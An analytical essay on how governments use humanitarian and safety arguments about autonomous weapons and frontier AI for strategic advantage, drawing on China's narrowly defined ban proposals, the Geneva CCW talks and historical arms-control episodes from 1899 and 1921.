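# How rival states use AI safety and ethics arguments for strategic advantage

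## Autonomous weapons, frontier AI and the forums where states argue about them

Governments argue in public about the dangers of military AI and of the most capable AI models. They do it at weapons talks in Geneva, in votes at the UN General Assembly, when justifying export controls, and in exchanges between the United States and China. These arguments can protect people, but they can also weaken a rival by shaming it or slowing down something it is building. A government may well want both at once, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each aim matters to it.

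On 13 April 2018 China's delegation to a UN meeting in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. On the same day China's air force released details of a contest for swarms of fully autonomous drones. Kania (2018), in *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the two announcements and judged that the diplomatic one was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons.

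A month later, Ma (2018) set out the contest's rules in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Nobody could intervene between take-off and landing, and the drones had to fly without satellite navigation. In one event, a swarm flew in close formation through four randomly placed gates. In another, it searched an area containing real targets and decoys, and lost points for every decoy it hit. The air force would give the winning technology priority in its projects.

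China's position was not necessarily hypocritical, because it had asked only for a ban on use. Its delegation confirmed this when campaigners asked, according to a statement that Human Rights Watch (2018) published the same day. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, also specified that the proposal did not cover development or production. A state can consistently develop a weapon while proposing that nobody use it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 similarly outlawed the use of poison gas but not the stockpiling of it. China was also not the only country with a swarm contest, although the United States, which had held one a year earlier, was not asking for a ban. DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Live-Fly Competition Begins* (2017) presented that contest, which the Pentagon's research agency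 ran for teams from the American military academies, as groundwork for offensive and defensive swarm tactics, though under human supervision.

Kania considered several explanations without settling on one. China may have wanted to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion on such weapons counts for more. It may have wanted credit for backing a ban while staying free to develop autonomous weapons that fell outside a narrow definition of the forbidden ones. Or its diplomats and military may not have been working to the same plan. There were also signs that China had real concerns about these weapons. A position paper it had submitted a few days earlier raised the problem of telling soldiers from civilians, and Kania expected a military that prizes centralised command to distrust machines it could not control.

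Two announcements on the same date are not enough to show which of these readings is right, and nothing in the record shows that anyone coordinated them. They do show that the ban China proposed, as China itself explained it, would not have prohibited the air force's contest.

### What the words cover

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN papers use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The ability to select targets distinguishes these weapons from the many older ones that only steer themselves, and the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats it as the core of the definition.

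The closest thing to an official definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has worked on the subject in Geneva since 2017. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still falls into this category if the target's parameters are set beforehand or if it is used only to destroy equipment.

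At the group's last session, in September 2026, the chair explained how to read the final version, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair said that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do. The group had considered definitions based on what a system was designed for, but did not adopt them. The chair also said that officers determine the group of targets when they pick out a particular formation and send the weapon against it, but that the weapon does the selecting when they name a class of targets, such as any tank in a certain valley, and let the weapon decide which objects to strike.

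Some popular examples are therefore hard to classify. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, illustrated the urgency of the Geneva talks with LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone that American forces deployed in February 2026 and that navigates autonomously towards a target. Autonomous navigation alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because the classification depends on whether a person or a machine selected the target.

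One fear about autonomous weapons is that they may mistake civilians for fighters and repeat the error faster than anyone can stop it. Other fears concern relations between states. A 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2024), lists the risks of an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and proliferation to non-state armed groups.

Decision-support AI sifts intelligence, ranks possible targets or proposes a plan, and a person then decides whether to attack. Critics worry that the person decides in name only. People tend to go along with what a machine recommends, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and an officer who has a few minutes to clear a long list of proposed targets is not really checking any of them. For the people on the ground, the result may be much the same as with an autonomous weapon. But under the GGE's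 wording, a tool that leaves the attack to a human operator falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, so a state could accept strict rules on autonomous weapons and keep using software that worries critics just as much.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main fears about these models are misuse and loss of control. Misuse would include a criminal group breaking into a power grid's computers, or someone with modest training producing a dangerous pathogen, with a model's help. Loss of control means a model acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot correct or stop it. Military AI and frontier AI can overlap, since an army can build a decision-support tool on top of a frontier model, but governments mostly argue about them in different forums.

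### How each forum decides

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, describes it as an umbrella treaty to which states can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. At the end of 2018 it had five protocols and 125 states parties. States put autonomous weapons on its agenda at the end of 2013. They held three informal meetings before the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in November 2017, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham points out that any interested state may attend the GGE, along with UN agencies, registered non-governmental organisations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

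The GGE only drafts and recommends. The CCW's members decide what to do with its drafts at an annual meeting or at a review conference every five years, and a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it. Every stage requires consensus, so a single state's objection can block a decision. Human Rights Watch, which cofounded the campaign for a ban, blames this rule above all for the lack of a treaty and says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have exploited it. In April 2018 the campaign thought negotiators could conclude a protocol by the end of 2019, but there is still no protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November 2026 one government's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was enough to remove it from the review conference's decision.

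A text that passes by consensus may conceal much disagreement. The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 with no state objecting. Shortly before, in the session that the United Nations transcript covers, Türkiye had said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the report restated duties each state already had, that references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard, and that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty. Many other delegations wanted it to be such a step. A legal commentary on the report, published by EJIL: Talk!, is titled *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (2026).

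The consensus rule also affects how much a state risks by making a proposal. Wareham records that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected any move to negotiate new law at the April 2018 meeting. Any one of them could have blocked negotiations, so China could call for a protocol with little risk that one would soon bind it. This makes the announcement weaker evidence of China's intentions, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because the same applies to every state that spoke in favour of a ban that week. Austria also did so, and it was still pursuing the issue six years later, when it put the 2024 resolution before the General Assembly.

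The Assembly, in New York, decides by majority vote. Each state has one vote and none has a veto, so a single state cannot block a text as it can in Geneva. A draft on weapons goes first to the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament, and then to the full membership. Austria's resolution passed the committee on 5 November 2024 and the Assembly on 2 December, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions in the Assembly. States may put the reasons for their votes on record in a statement called an explanation of vote.

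Despite this openness, Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so a government can vote for one and change nothing at home. Big military powers can also influence the text even when a large majority supports it. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution set up consultations but not treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed negotiations. The Assembly does allow debate on a wider range of subjects than the CCW. Debate in the CCW centres on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. In the Assembly, delegations can also raise human rights, proliferation or the danger of an arms race.

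Bilateral talks need no vote. The two governments usually negotiate in private and can trade a concession on AI for one on something else. They can also discuss frontier models, which fit poorly within the CCW because it is a treaty about weapons. Outsiders learn only what the two governments choose to publish, and each often publishes its own version. Third countries have no say, even when they share the risk.

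### Framings, motives and whether an argument is right

The same system can attract humanitarian, safety and bias objections. A humanitarian framing focuses on the people a weapon may kill or injure, and appeals to the law of armed conflict. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres used this framing at the November 2026 review conference, where he said that even war has limits and asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The ICRC (2026) also used it when proposing to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly. A safety framing is about systems that fail, fall into the wrong hands or escape control. A bias framing is about systems that err more often against some groups than others, perhaps because those groups were scarce in the training data.

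All of these framings appear in the draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). It would forbid attacks on civilians and have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly alter its own mission through machine learning in the field and that operators can deactivate it in time. It also asks for measures against bias in data sets. The first of these remedies is a prohibition and the others are engineering or testing requirements, and they affect states unequally. A ban on a class of weapon hurts whichever state is ahead in building it, while elaborate testing requirements are easier to meet for states that already have the laboratories.

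A state's motive for adopting a framing is a separate matter. A state acts from sincere concern when it backs a measure because it expects the measure to reduce a harm it cares about. It uses an argument instrumentally when it backs the measure, or cites the harm, because doing so improves its position against a rival. Both motives are usually present, since a government is made up of many offices. The diplomat who drafts a statement may worry about civilians, while the ministry officials who clear it worry about a competitor's drones. Commercial interests also play a part. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu and Harjani, 2026) names the defence industry and geopolitical tension as the two main causes of division in the GGE.

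None of this settles whether an argument is right. China's 2018 position paper raised the concern that an autonomous weapon may fail to tell soldiers from civilians. Even if Beijing did not care about civilians and included the line to embarrass Washington, whether machines can make the distinction would still depend on their sensors, their training data and the clutter of the place where they fight. The air force's contest makes China's motive look worse, but it also partly supports the argument. Its organisers deducted points for striking decoys, and Ma listed target recognition among the technologies that the event would test severely, which suggests that engineers had not yet solved the problem. The support is only partial because telling a real target from a dummy is a different task from telling a soldier from a farmer, and quite possibly an easier one.

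A sincere argument can also be wrong. A delegate may be fully convinced that no machine will ever be able to tell a soldier from a civilian, but this is a prediction about engineering that trials could refute.

Even when a government's argument is true, the government's motive helps in guessing whether it will keep to a rule once the rule exists, and is a reason to look for what the argument leaves out. China's delegation, for example, warned of a danger to civilians and proposed a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on building them.

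## How an argument about risk can work to a state's advantage

Identical rules can disadvantage one state much more than another. Diplomats knew this long before AI. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a study of why great powers negotiate limits on weapons, distinguishes three aims. Negotiators may seek disarmament, which means fewer weapons, stability, which means removing the weapons that reward whoever strikes first, or advantage, which means keeping countries they consider dangerous weaker than countries they consider peaceful. A state that wants an advantage can ask for stricter limits on its adversary than on itself, as Britain and the United States did between the world wars when they held Japan to six-tenths of their naval strength. It can also propose identical limits on a technology that its adversary needs more.

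A government that uses an argument about risk to gain an advantage isn't always being cynical. If it sees its rival as the most likely cause of the next war, it has reason to think that weakening the rival makes war less likely. An argument about safety, bias or humanitarian harm can serve such a government in at least six ways, all of which can work even if the argument is true.

### Six routes from an argument to an advantage

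The most direct way for a state to gain an advantage is to propose a limit that binds its rival more than itself. It picks a capability that the rival leads in or depends on, describes the harm it can do, and proposes that everyone give it up, knowing that it would lose little itself. Britain's 1921 proposal that all navies scrap their submarines would have had this effect, because submarines threatened British sea power more than they served it. The plan fails if the rival recognizes the imbalance and refuses, since under a consensus rule one refusal can block the proposal. If the plan succeeds, the rule also binds the proposer, which may later need the weapon it gave up.

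A government can also support a ban while exempting its own programmes from it. It condemns a danger in broad terms, then negotiates a definition that covers its rival's weapons but not its own. Winston Churchill mocked this tactic in a speech of October 1928, published by the International Churchill Society, in which the animals in a zoo hold a disarmament conference. The rhinoceros proposes to prohibit teeth as barbarous but allow horns, which it calls mainly defensive. The lion and the tiger defend teeth and claws as honourable weapons. The bear would ban both teeth and horns and let quarrelling animals hug each other instead. Because every delegation can use this tactic, it often produces competing definitions and no ban. A narrow definition also protects any of the rival's programmes that fall outside it.

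A state can sometimes gain more from how other governments receive a proposed rule than from the rule itself. Many governments have no leading AI industry and worry about what the countries that have one will do. A state can take up their concerns on a point where it gives up little, leave its rival to object in public, and hope for their support on other matters. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition* (Pomozova and Litvak, 2025) suggests that a Chinese foreign ministry paper of November 2022 can be read this way, as a possible bid for world leadership in AI ethics. American, European and Russian documents emphasised superiority in AI, whereas the Chinese paper referred to "the common well-being of all mankind". But uncommitted states have their own interests. They can welcome the text and give nothing in return, and they can compare it with what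 its sponsor does at home.

A state that has fallen behind may point to the danger of a new technology and propose a freeze or a long negotiation to gain time to catch up or to save money. Russia's war minister had such a plan in 1898. He wanted a ten-year halt to new field guns, which Russia could hardly afford. Such a proposal works only if the rival stops, which talks alone don't ensure. A rival that keeps working during the negotiations gains from the delay.

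Governments also cite the danger of a rival's programme to present their own build-up as a precaution, or their refusal to sell a technology as a duty. *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015) recounts that in 1899 the British War Office called its recent rearmament a measure "of precaution and prudence" in view of what other states were doing. The War Office also argued that better weapons made for more peace, having counted 77 years of war in the fourteenth century and only 21 so far in the nineteenth. But the rival can make the same case, so each build-up becomes a justification for the next. Refusals to sell also invite retaliation. Pomozova and Litvak, drawing on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, describe how China answered American bans on exporting advanced chips with restrictions on gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In their view, American sanctions have also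 pushed other countries to develop their own industries.

Finally, a moral argument can damage the rival's reputation. A government picks a practice or quotation that outsiders will find repellent, presents it as the rival's policy and demands that the rival disown it. If the rival refuses, it looks guilty, and if it agrees, it limits its own options. The United States and China both make accusations that could be used this way. Pomozova and Litvak mention American warnings about dormant Chinese malware in vital computer networks, and a Chinese state television report that OpenAI had quietly removed a ban on military use of its technology. Such an accusation has to hold up when checked, and it damages the accuser's own reputation if the accuser does the same thing.

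### What a state's support for a rule reveals

A small model, offered only as an illustration and not taken from the literature, shows why support for a rule can be poor evidence of concern. Suppose that a state backs a rule if

s − c + w·r > 0

Here s is the safety the state expects to gain, c is the state's loss from the rule, r is its rival's loss from the rule, and w is the weight the state puts on relative position. If w = 0, the state does not care how the rival fares. In the model, w is always below 1, so the state never counts a rival's loss as much as an equal loss of its own.

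This example sets w = 0.5 and compares a concerned state, with s = 3, to an indifferent one, with s = 0. Under one rule, the technological leader loses 6 and the follower loses 2. Under another, each loses 4.

| Rule | State | Score if concerned (s = 3) | Score if indifferent (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader pays 6, follower pays 2 | Follower | 4 | 1 |
| Leader pays 6, follower pays 2 | Leader | −2 | −5 |
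| Each pays 4 | Either | 1 | −2 |

Under the unequal rule, a concerned follower scores 3 − 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 and supports the rule. An indifferent follower scores 1 and also supports it, so a follower's support does not show that it is concerned. The leader scores 3 − 6 + 0.5 × 2 = −2 and refuses, although it cares about the danger as much as the concerned follower, so its refusal does not show that it is indifferent. If each side loses 4 under the rule, a concerned state supports it and an indifferent one refuses, so a state's answer shows whether it is concerned.

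Rearranging the formula shows that a state supports a rule when s is greater than c − w·r. Under the unequal rule, the follower's threshold is −1, so it would accept the rule even if the rule made it slightly less safe. The leader's threshold is 5. With equal costs, the threshold is 2, which lies between the values of s for the indifferent state and the concerned one.

In practice, outsiders have to estimate these burdens, and governments have good reason to exaggerate their own. The model also assumes that a state's support brings the rule into effect. That was not the case in Geneva in 2018, because other states were ready to block negotiations on a ban. This is one reason to give more weight to commitments that are expensive or hard to reverse.

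### Russia and the Hague conference of 1899

In the 1890s France developed a 75 mm field gun that absorbed its own recoil, so gunners no longer had to re-aim it after each shot. Early prototypes could fire 22 rounds a minute. Stevenson (2018), in *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914*, explains how the gun led Russia to call for a conference on arms limitation.

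In February 1898 Russia's war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, told Tsar Nicholas II about the French gun and a new German one. He estimated that buying quick-firing guns would cost Russia 130 million roubles and its rival Austria-Hungary 100 million. Russia was already spending heavily on its navy and in East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow. Kuropatkin therefore proposed that the two empires put off renewing their artillery for ten years and ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute, a limit above the one round a minute that Russia's existing guns fired.

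Kuropatkin wanted to gain time, but Austria-Hungary would have saved money too. The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, made the idea broader and more self-interested. He thought a pact between two empires would leave both weaker against everyone else, and that stopping an invention from spreading was almost impossible. Limits on troops and budgets would be easier to monitor, and they might favour Russia because of its large standing army. His ministry also hoped a display of peaceful intentions would make it easier for Russia to expand in East Asia.

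Russia's circular of August 1898 called for "the triumph of the grand ideal of universal peace", in the translation given in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*. Many people took this to mean disarmament, but Hawkins (1986) points out in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that the Russians wanted only to stop armaments from growing.

Over a million people signed a petition in support, according to Hucker, but most governments suspected a hidden motive. Kaiser Wilhelm II concluded that Russia could no longer afford to keep up. The War Office wanted to be sure that the conference was not a ruse to shrink the Royal Navy so that other powers could combine against it. France, Russia's ally, had just acquired the best field gun in Europe, and its leaders feared that Russia would deprive them of it to save money. Kuropatkin had first suggested the rule to restrain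 Austria-Hungary, but it would have hurt France more, and he had to go to Paris to reassure the French.

Russia's agenda of January 1899 included limits on automatic rifles and on dropping explosives from balloons, but none on quick-firing artillery. Stevenson attributes this partly to the Russian War Ministry's decision in the summer of 1898, around the time of the circular, to buy quick-firing guns itself because it wrongly believed that Germany already had them. At the conference, which opened in May 1899, the delegates soon abandoned limits on overall arms spending as impractical, and instead invited governments to look into whether such limits were desirable. They adopted declarations against using expanding bullets and asphyxiating gas, and a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. They also set up a permanent court of arbitration, which Hucker considers the conference's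 most enduring result. Most British peace campaigners had also concentrated on arbitration.

The tsar's motives were mixed. He had met Ivan Bloch and been reading his work, which argued that modern weapons were making war impossibly destructive, but he also agreed with relatives who said that Russia must not look unable to compete. Historians know this from the private papers of ministers and officials, because the circular by itself could have come from either a sincere tsar or a calculating one. Bloch's case also did not depend on Russia's finances. He predicted that the next great war would be long, bankrupt nations and break up the social order, which was close to what happened after 1914.

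### Britain's case against the submarine, 1921–22

The five main naval powers met in Washington in November 1921 to limit their fleets. They agreed to limit battleships in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.67 each for France and Italy. They found it harder to agree on submarines. German submarines had sunk merchant ships without warning during the First World War, and people were still horrified by it. The United States first proposed a limit of 90,000 tons of submarines each for itself and Britain, and 54,000 tons for Japan.

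Britain wanted submarines abolished. On 22 December 1921, Lord Lee, the minister in charge of the navy, argued that they were useful mainly for destroying commerce, and that this meant murder and piracy at sea. He offered to scrap all 80,000 tons of Britain's own submarines, which he called the largest such fleet in the world, if the other powers scrapped theirs. Britain stood to gain more from this than it gave up. Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921* compares the offer with what American naval officers were writing in private. Captain H. H. Bemis wrote that the submarine was one of two weapons challenging British supremacy, so Britain would naturally be glad to see it outlawed. Captain Sinclair Cannon added that the British fleet would be freer to attack if there were few submarines about.

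Albert Sarraut replied for France that the submarine was an excellent defensive weapon for a country with few battleships, and that France needed it all the more after the sacrifices it had been asked to make in battleships. (It had wanted a ratio of 3.5.) The war, he said, gave reason for condemning the belligerent "but not for condemning the submarine". The French prime minister, Aristide Briand, had also described submarines as defensive ships and battleships as attacking ones, and would accept cuts only in battleships, according to a message preserved in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Like the animals in Churchill's zoo fable, each side was classifying its own preferred weapon as the respectable one.

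Britain failed to persuade the others to abolish submarines. Arthur Balfour, who led its delegation, reminded the Italians how much they depended on trade by sea, but they preferred limits on how navies used submarines. Japan also asked for stricter rules of use. The United States had favoured abolition at the Paris peace conference three years earlier, but now regarded Japan as its most likely enemy and wanted submarines to defend its Pacific islands.

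The United States then suggested 60,000 tons of submarines each for itself and Britain, with the other three powers keeping what they had. Britain accepted at once. France insisted on 90,000 tons, almost three times its existing submarine fleet. The Spectator (1922) reported Balfour's reply that so many submarines, out of all proportion to the French battle fleet, were obviously meant for sinking merchant ships.

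On 30 December Lee tried to shame the French into accepting restrictions. He quoted Captain Castex, a French naval officer, as writing in an article that Germany was absolutely justified in waging unrestricted submarine warfare, and said France could clear itself only by adopting a set of American resolutions on the subject. Admiral de Bon, the French naval delegate, called the article a "monstrosity" and disowned it on behalf of the French navy. But Lee had given the French a fair grievance by attributing to Castex opinions that Castex was summarising as German doctrine. The Spectator acknowledged this in February, though it found that Castex did think the German view largely justified. When the French ambassador defended the article, Lee refused to withdraw the charge, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand.

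Britain had prepared for a refusal. In a secret dispatch, Churchill, then a cabinet minister, praised the campaign to abolish submarines but thought it had very little chance. If it failed, he told Balfour, Britain must insist "at all costs" on complete freedom to build ships of less than about 10,000 tons. Balfour duly announced that Britain could accept no limit on vessels capable of dealing with submarines, so the humanitarian case against submarines had become a reason to build other weapons. The British did not necessarily want the campaign to fail. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the American navy, recorded that they expected to get the submarine abolished eventually if they kept pressing for it.

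The conference set no limit on the number or tonnage of submarines. But it adopted a treaty, based on the American resolutions, that banned using submarines to destroy commerce and made violations punishable as piracy. The treaty never became binding because France did not ratify it.

Lee's argument was self-interested, but later events supported it. In the Second World War, German and American submarines mainly attacked merchant ships and sank them without warning. Sarraut also had a point, because a country with few battleships had fewer alternatives to submarines. In terms of the model, abolition was a small loss for Britain and a large one for France. Britain's support and France's refusal are therefore very weak evidence of how much either government cared about drowned sailors.

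### Talk of an AI race

Governments and companies often justify an AI build-up by saying that they are in a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the possible effects of this language separately from those of an actual race. They concluded that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They assessed incentives and did not measure how often this happens. They also recognised that the talk of a race reflected real changes in strategy, as companies competed for scarce researchers and states such as China announced plans to lead.

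In the model, such talk could do harm even if nobody became less concerned about safety. A state with s = 3 supports a rule that costs each side 4, because its score is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. If its officials become convinced that whoever falls behind loses everything, and so put the cost of the same rule at 8 for each side, the score becomes 3 − 8 + 4 = −1 and the state rejects the rule.

Companies can profit from this effect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology firms promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay opposing AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind the article, so the article does not independently confirm his earlier paper.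 An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) also objects that treating AI geopolitics as a race hides the political and economic conditions that shape the technology. Other researchers are less sure that the race is the main problem. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents a debate over whether the greatest risks come from rapid competition or from the ambiguous period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like reasoning across many tasks.

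Pomozova and Litvak extend the idea of competition to ethics, using the term "discursive competition" for a contest over whose principles and vocabulary other countries adopt. Almost every government document on AI that they discuss endorses human rights, security and transparency, but in their view the shared wording often hides different goals. They support this by comparing official texts, which is reasonable evidence that governments compete over language but weaker evidence of what those governments believe.

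They are also advising Russia, one of the competitors. Both work at universities in Moscow. Russia trails the United States and China in computing power and research, and they recommend that it catch up by forming "ethical coalitions" with countries that share its values. They quote Russia's national AI strategy, which requires that the spread of ethical norms "should not hinder the pace" of AI development.

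## China's proposals to ban a narrowly defined class of weapons

China has backed some form of treaty on autonomous weapons since 2016. Critics say its proposed ban would cover almost nothing, and that the narrow definition mainly protects the weapons China is developing. If they are right, China is using the tactic Churchill mocked in his disarmament fable, in which each zoo animal proposes banning the other animals' weapons but not its own. China set out its position in a few short papers for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and changed some important parts of it over time.

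### How the proposals changed

In December 2016, at the CCW's fifth review conference, China submitted a paper supporting a legally binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. It cited as a model the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which CCW members had adopted in 1995. That protocol covers only lasers designed specifically to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers to measure distances or guide bombs. It prohibits using or transferring blinding lasers, but not developing or making them. A government that wanted a sweeping ban would probably not have chosen this model. A narrow ban may still be useful, since blinding lasers never became a normal weapon of war.

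China's April 2018 paper added a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems that listed five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A few days later, the Chinese delegation called for a ban on using such weapons. China thus used the same definition to set the scope of both the talks and the proposed ban, so a weapon that lacked even one of the features fell outside both.

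In December 2021, at the next review conference, China broadened its focus from weapons to all military uses of AI. It asked countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, a request that would most constrain whichever state is ahead.

The largest change came in 2022. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the five features, which had previously defined autonomous weapons in general, to define only an "unacceptable" kind. It proposed that states prohibit this kind through a legal instrument, again modelled on the blinding-laser protocol, and regulate the remaining, "acceptable" kind. (The unofficial translation dated July and the UN document dated 9 August are the same paper.) China made a real concession by accepting that weapons outside its list might also need rules, but it wanted each country to choose those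 rules according to its "own national situation". It also recommended self-restraint in research, training for the people who develop and use the weapons, and ethical norms, which it thought the international community could work out first.

China has since attached conditions to the treaty. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a legal analysis by Gerald Mako, quotes a 2024 Chinese statement supporting a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025 China told the First Committee that it would support negotiations "when the conditions are mature". Mako explains that these conditions include prior agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on what the rules should cover. In Geneva that agreement requires consensus, so any state that opposes the treaty, including China, can prevent the conditions from being met.

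China's next paper, *Working paper* (2025) of 27 November, called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for the subject and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. It mentioned neither a ban nor the five features, and gave more space to China's work on clearing landmines. But the paper dealt with the whole convention, and Mako found the criteria unchanged in China's contributions to the GGE through 2025, so the omission does not show that China had dropped the idea. China did not elaborate on the criteria in writing the following year either. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists five working papers for the 2026 sessions, none of them Chinese.

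### Five features, all required

As China described them in 2022, the features of an unacceptable weapon are:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries a charge, and has the means, sufficient to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
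5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China proposed to prohibit weapons with "all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only four of them would fall outside the ban. But the proposal introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to", which makes the test ambiguous. Negotiators could read the phrase as permission to add a sixth condition, which would narrow the ban further, or as leaving room to prohibit other kinds of weapon later.

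The fourth feature, that the weapon kills regardless of its target, limits the ban the most. International humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and such a weapon can only make attacks of that kind. Since every weapon on China's prohibited list must have this feature, the ban would cover only weapons that an army could not lawfully use anyway. It might still have some value, because a treaty that names a weapon is easier to invoke than a general principle and might discourage states from starting work on one.

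The third feature narrows the ban in a more practical way, because few commanders would want a weapon they could not call off. Kania expected China's military to be similarly reluctant.

The 2022 paper also leaves some weapons neither banned nor acceptable. Acceptable weapons are "always under human control", can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the basic principles of humanitarian law. If a weapon attacks only tanks but nobody can stop it, the ban does not apply because the weapon is not indiscriminate, yet it is not acceptable because nobody can suspend it. Mako reads the paper as permitting any weapon that lacks at least one of the five features, provided that humans are involved to an "appropriate" degree. A state with a weapon like the tank example would probably read it the same way, but China has not spelled this out, and a stricter reading would be just as faithful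 to the text.

### Four weapons under two definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a much broader definition than China does. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, regardless of whether the weapon learns, its operators can switch it off, or it can tell a soldier from a civilian.

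The table applies both tests to four simplified examples of weapons, and the results depend on the following assumptions. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, a ship-defence gun detects and fires at incoming missiles while the crew watches and can turn it off. A loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles until it finds a target, looks for any tank in a certain area, and its operator can recall it. A drone's operator selects one vehicle on a screen, and after jamming cuts the radio link, the drone follows that vehicle and hits it. An armed swarm learns as it fights and has no off switch. The swarm appears twice because the description doesn't specify whom it attacks.

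| Weapon | Chinese features present | Would China's test ban it? | Does it meet China's conditions for "acceptable"? | Is it autonomous under the ICRC definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun on automatic | Lethality | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition looking for any tank | Lethality | No | Yes, while recall works | Yes |
| Drone that homes in after losing its link | Lethality, no termination | No | No | No, because a person chose the target |
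| Self-learning swarm that attacks only people it identifies as soldiers | All except indiscriminate killing | No | No | Yes |
| Self-learning swarm that attacks anyone | All five | Yes | No | Yes |

China's test covers only the last of these weapons. It excludes even a self-learning swarm with no off switch if the swarm makes some attempt to choose its targets. The ICRC definition covers the gun, the munition and both versions of the swarm.

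The drone is the doubtful case. If it loses the chosen vehicle and searches for another, it is selecting a target itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense. The munition, conversely, can stop counting as autonomous depending on how it is used. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gives the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The American military calls it semi-autonomous if the operator fires it at a specific tank, and autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter and find one.

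Comparing the last column with China's ban is a little unfair, however, because the ICRC does not want to ban every weapon that fits its definition. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and would allow the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a bus carrying troops, which is a military target only while it carries them and may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes. Under these rules the gun in the table, a type many navies have, and the tank-hunting munition would stay legal, and both swarms would be illegal.

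The two approaches therefore differ most over a case missing from the table, in which the operator sends the loitering munition to look for enemy infantry instead of tanks and can still recall it. The ICRC would prohibit this. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Under China's test, the same munition could be acceptable if its operators kept control of it and its use complied with humanitarian law. China did ask the GGE in 2022 to distinguish weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment, but it proposed no rule based on the distinction.

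### Why the test is so narrow

Kania suspected in 2018 that China wanted credit for supporting a ban while its own programmes went ahead. Mako, writing eight years later, is harsher. He calls China's position comfortable and nearly free of risk because the five-part test leaves out many of the capabilities China is developing. He does not name any of these programmes, so his case rests on the wording of the test. The table suggests he is right about that wording, since the weapons armies would most plausibly want all fall outside the ban.

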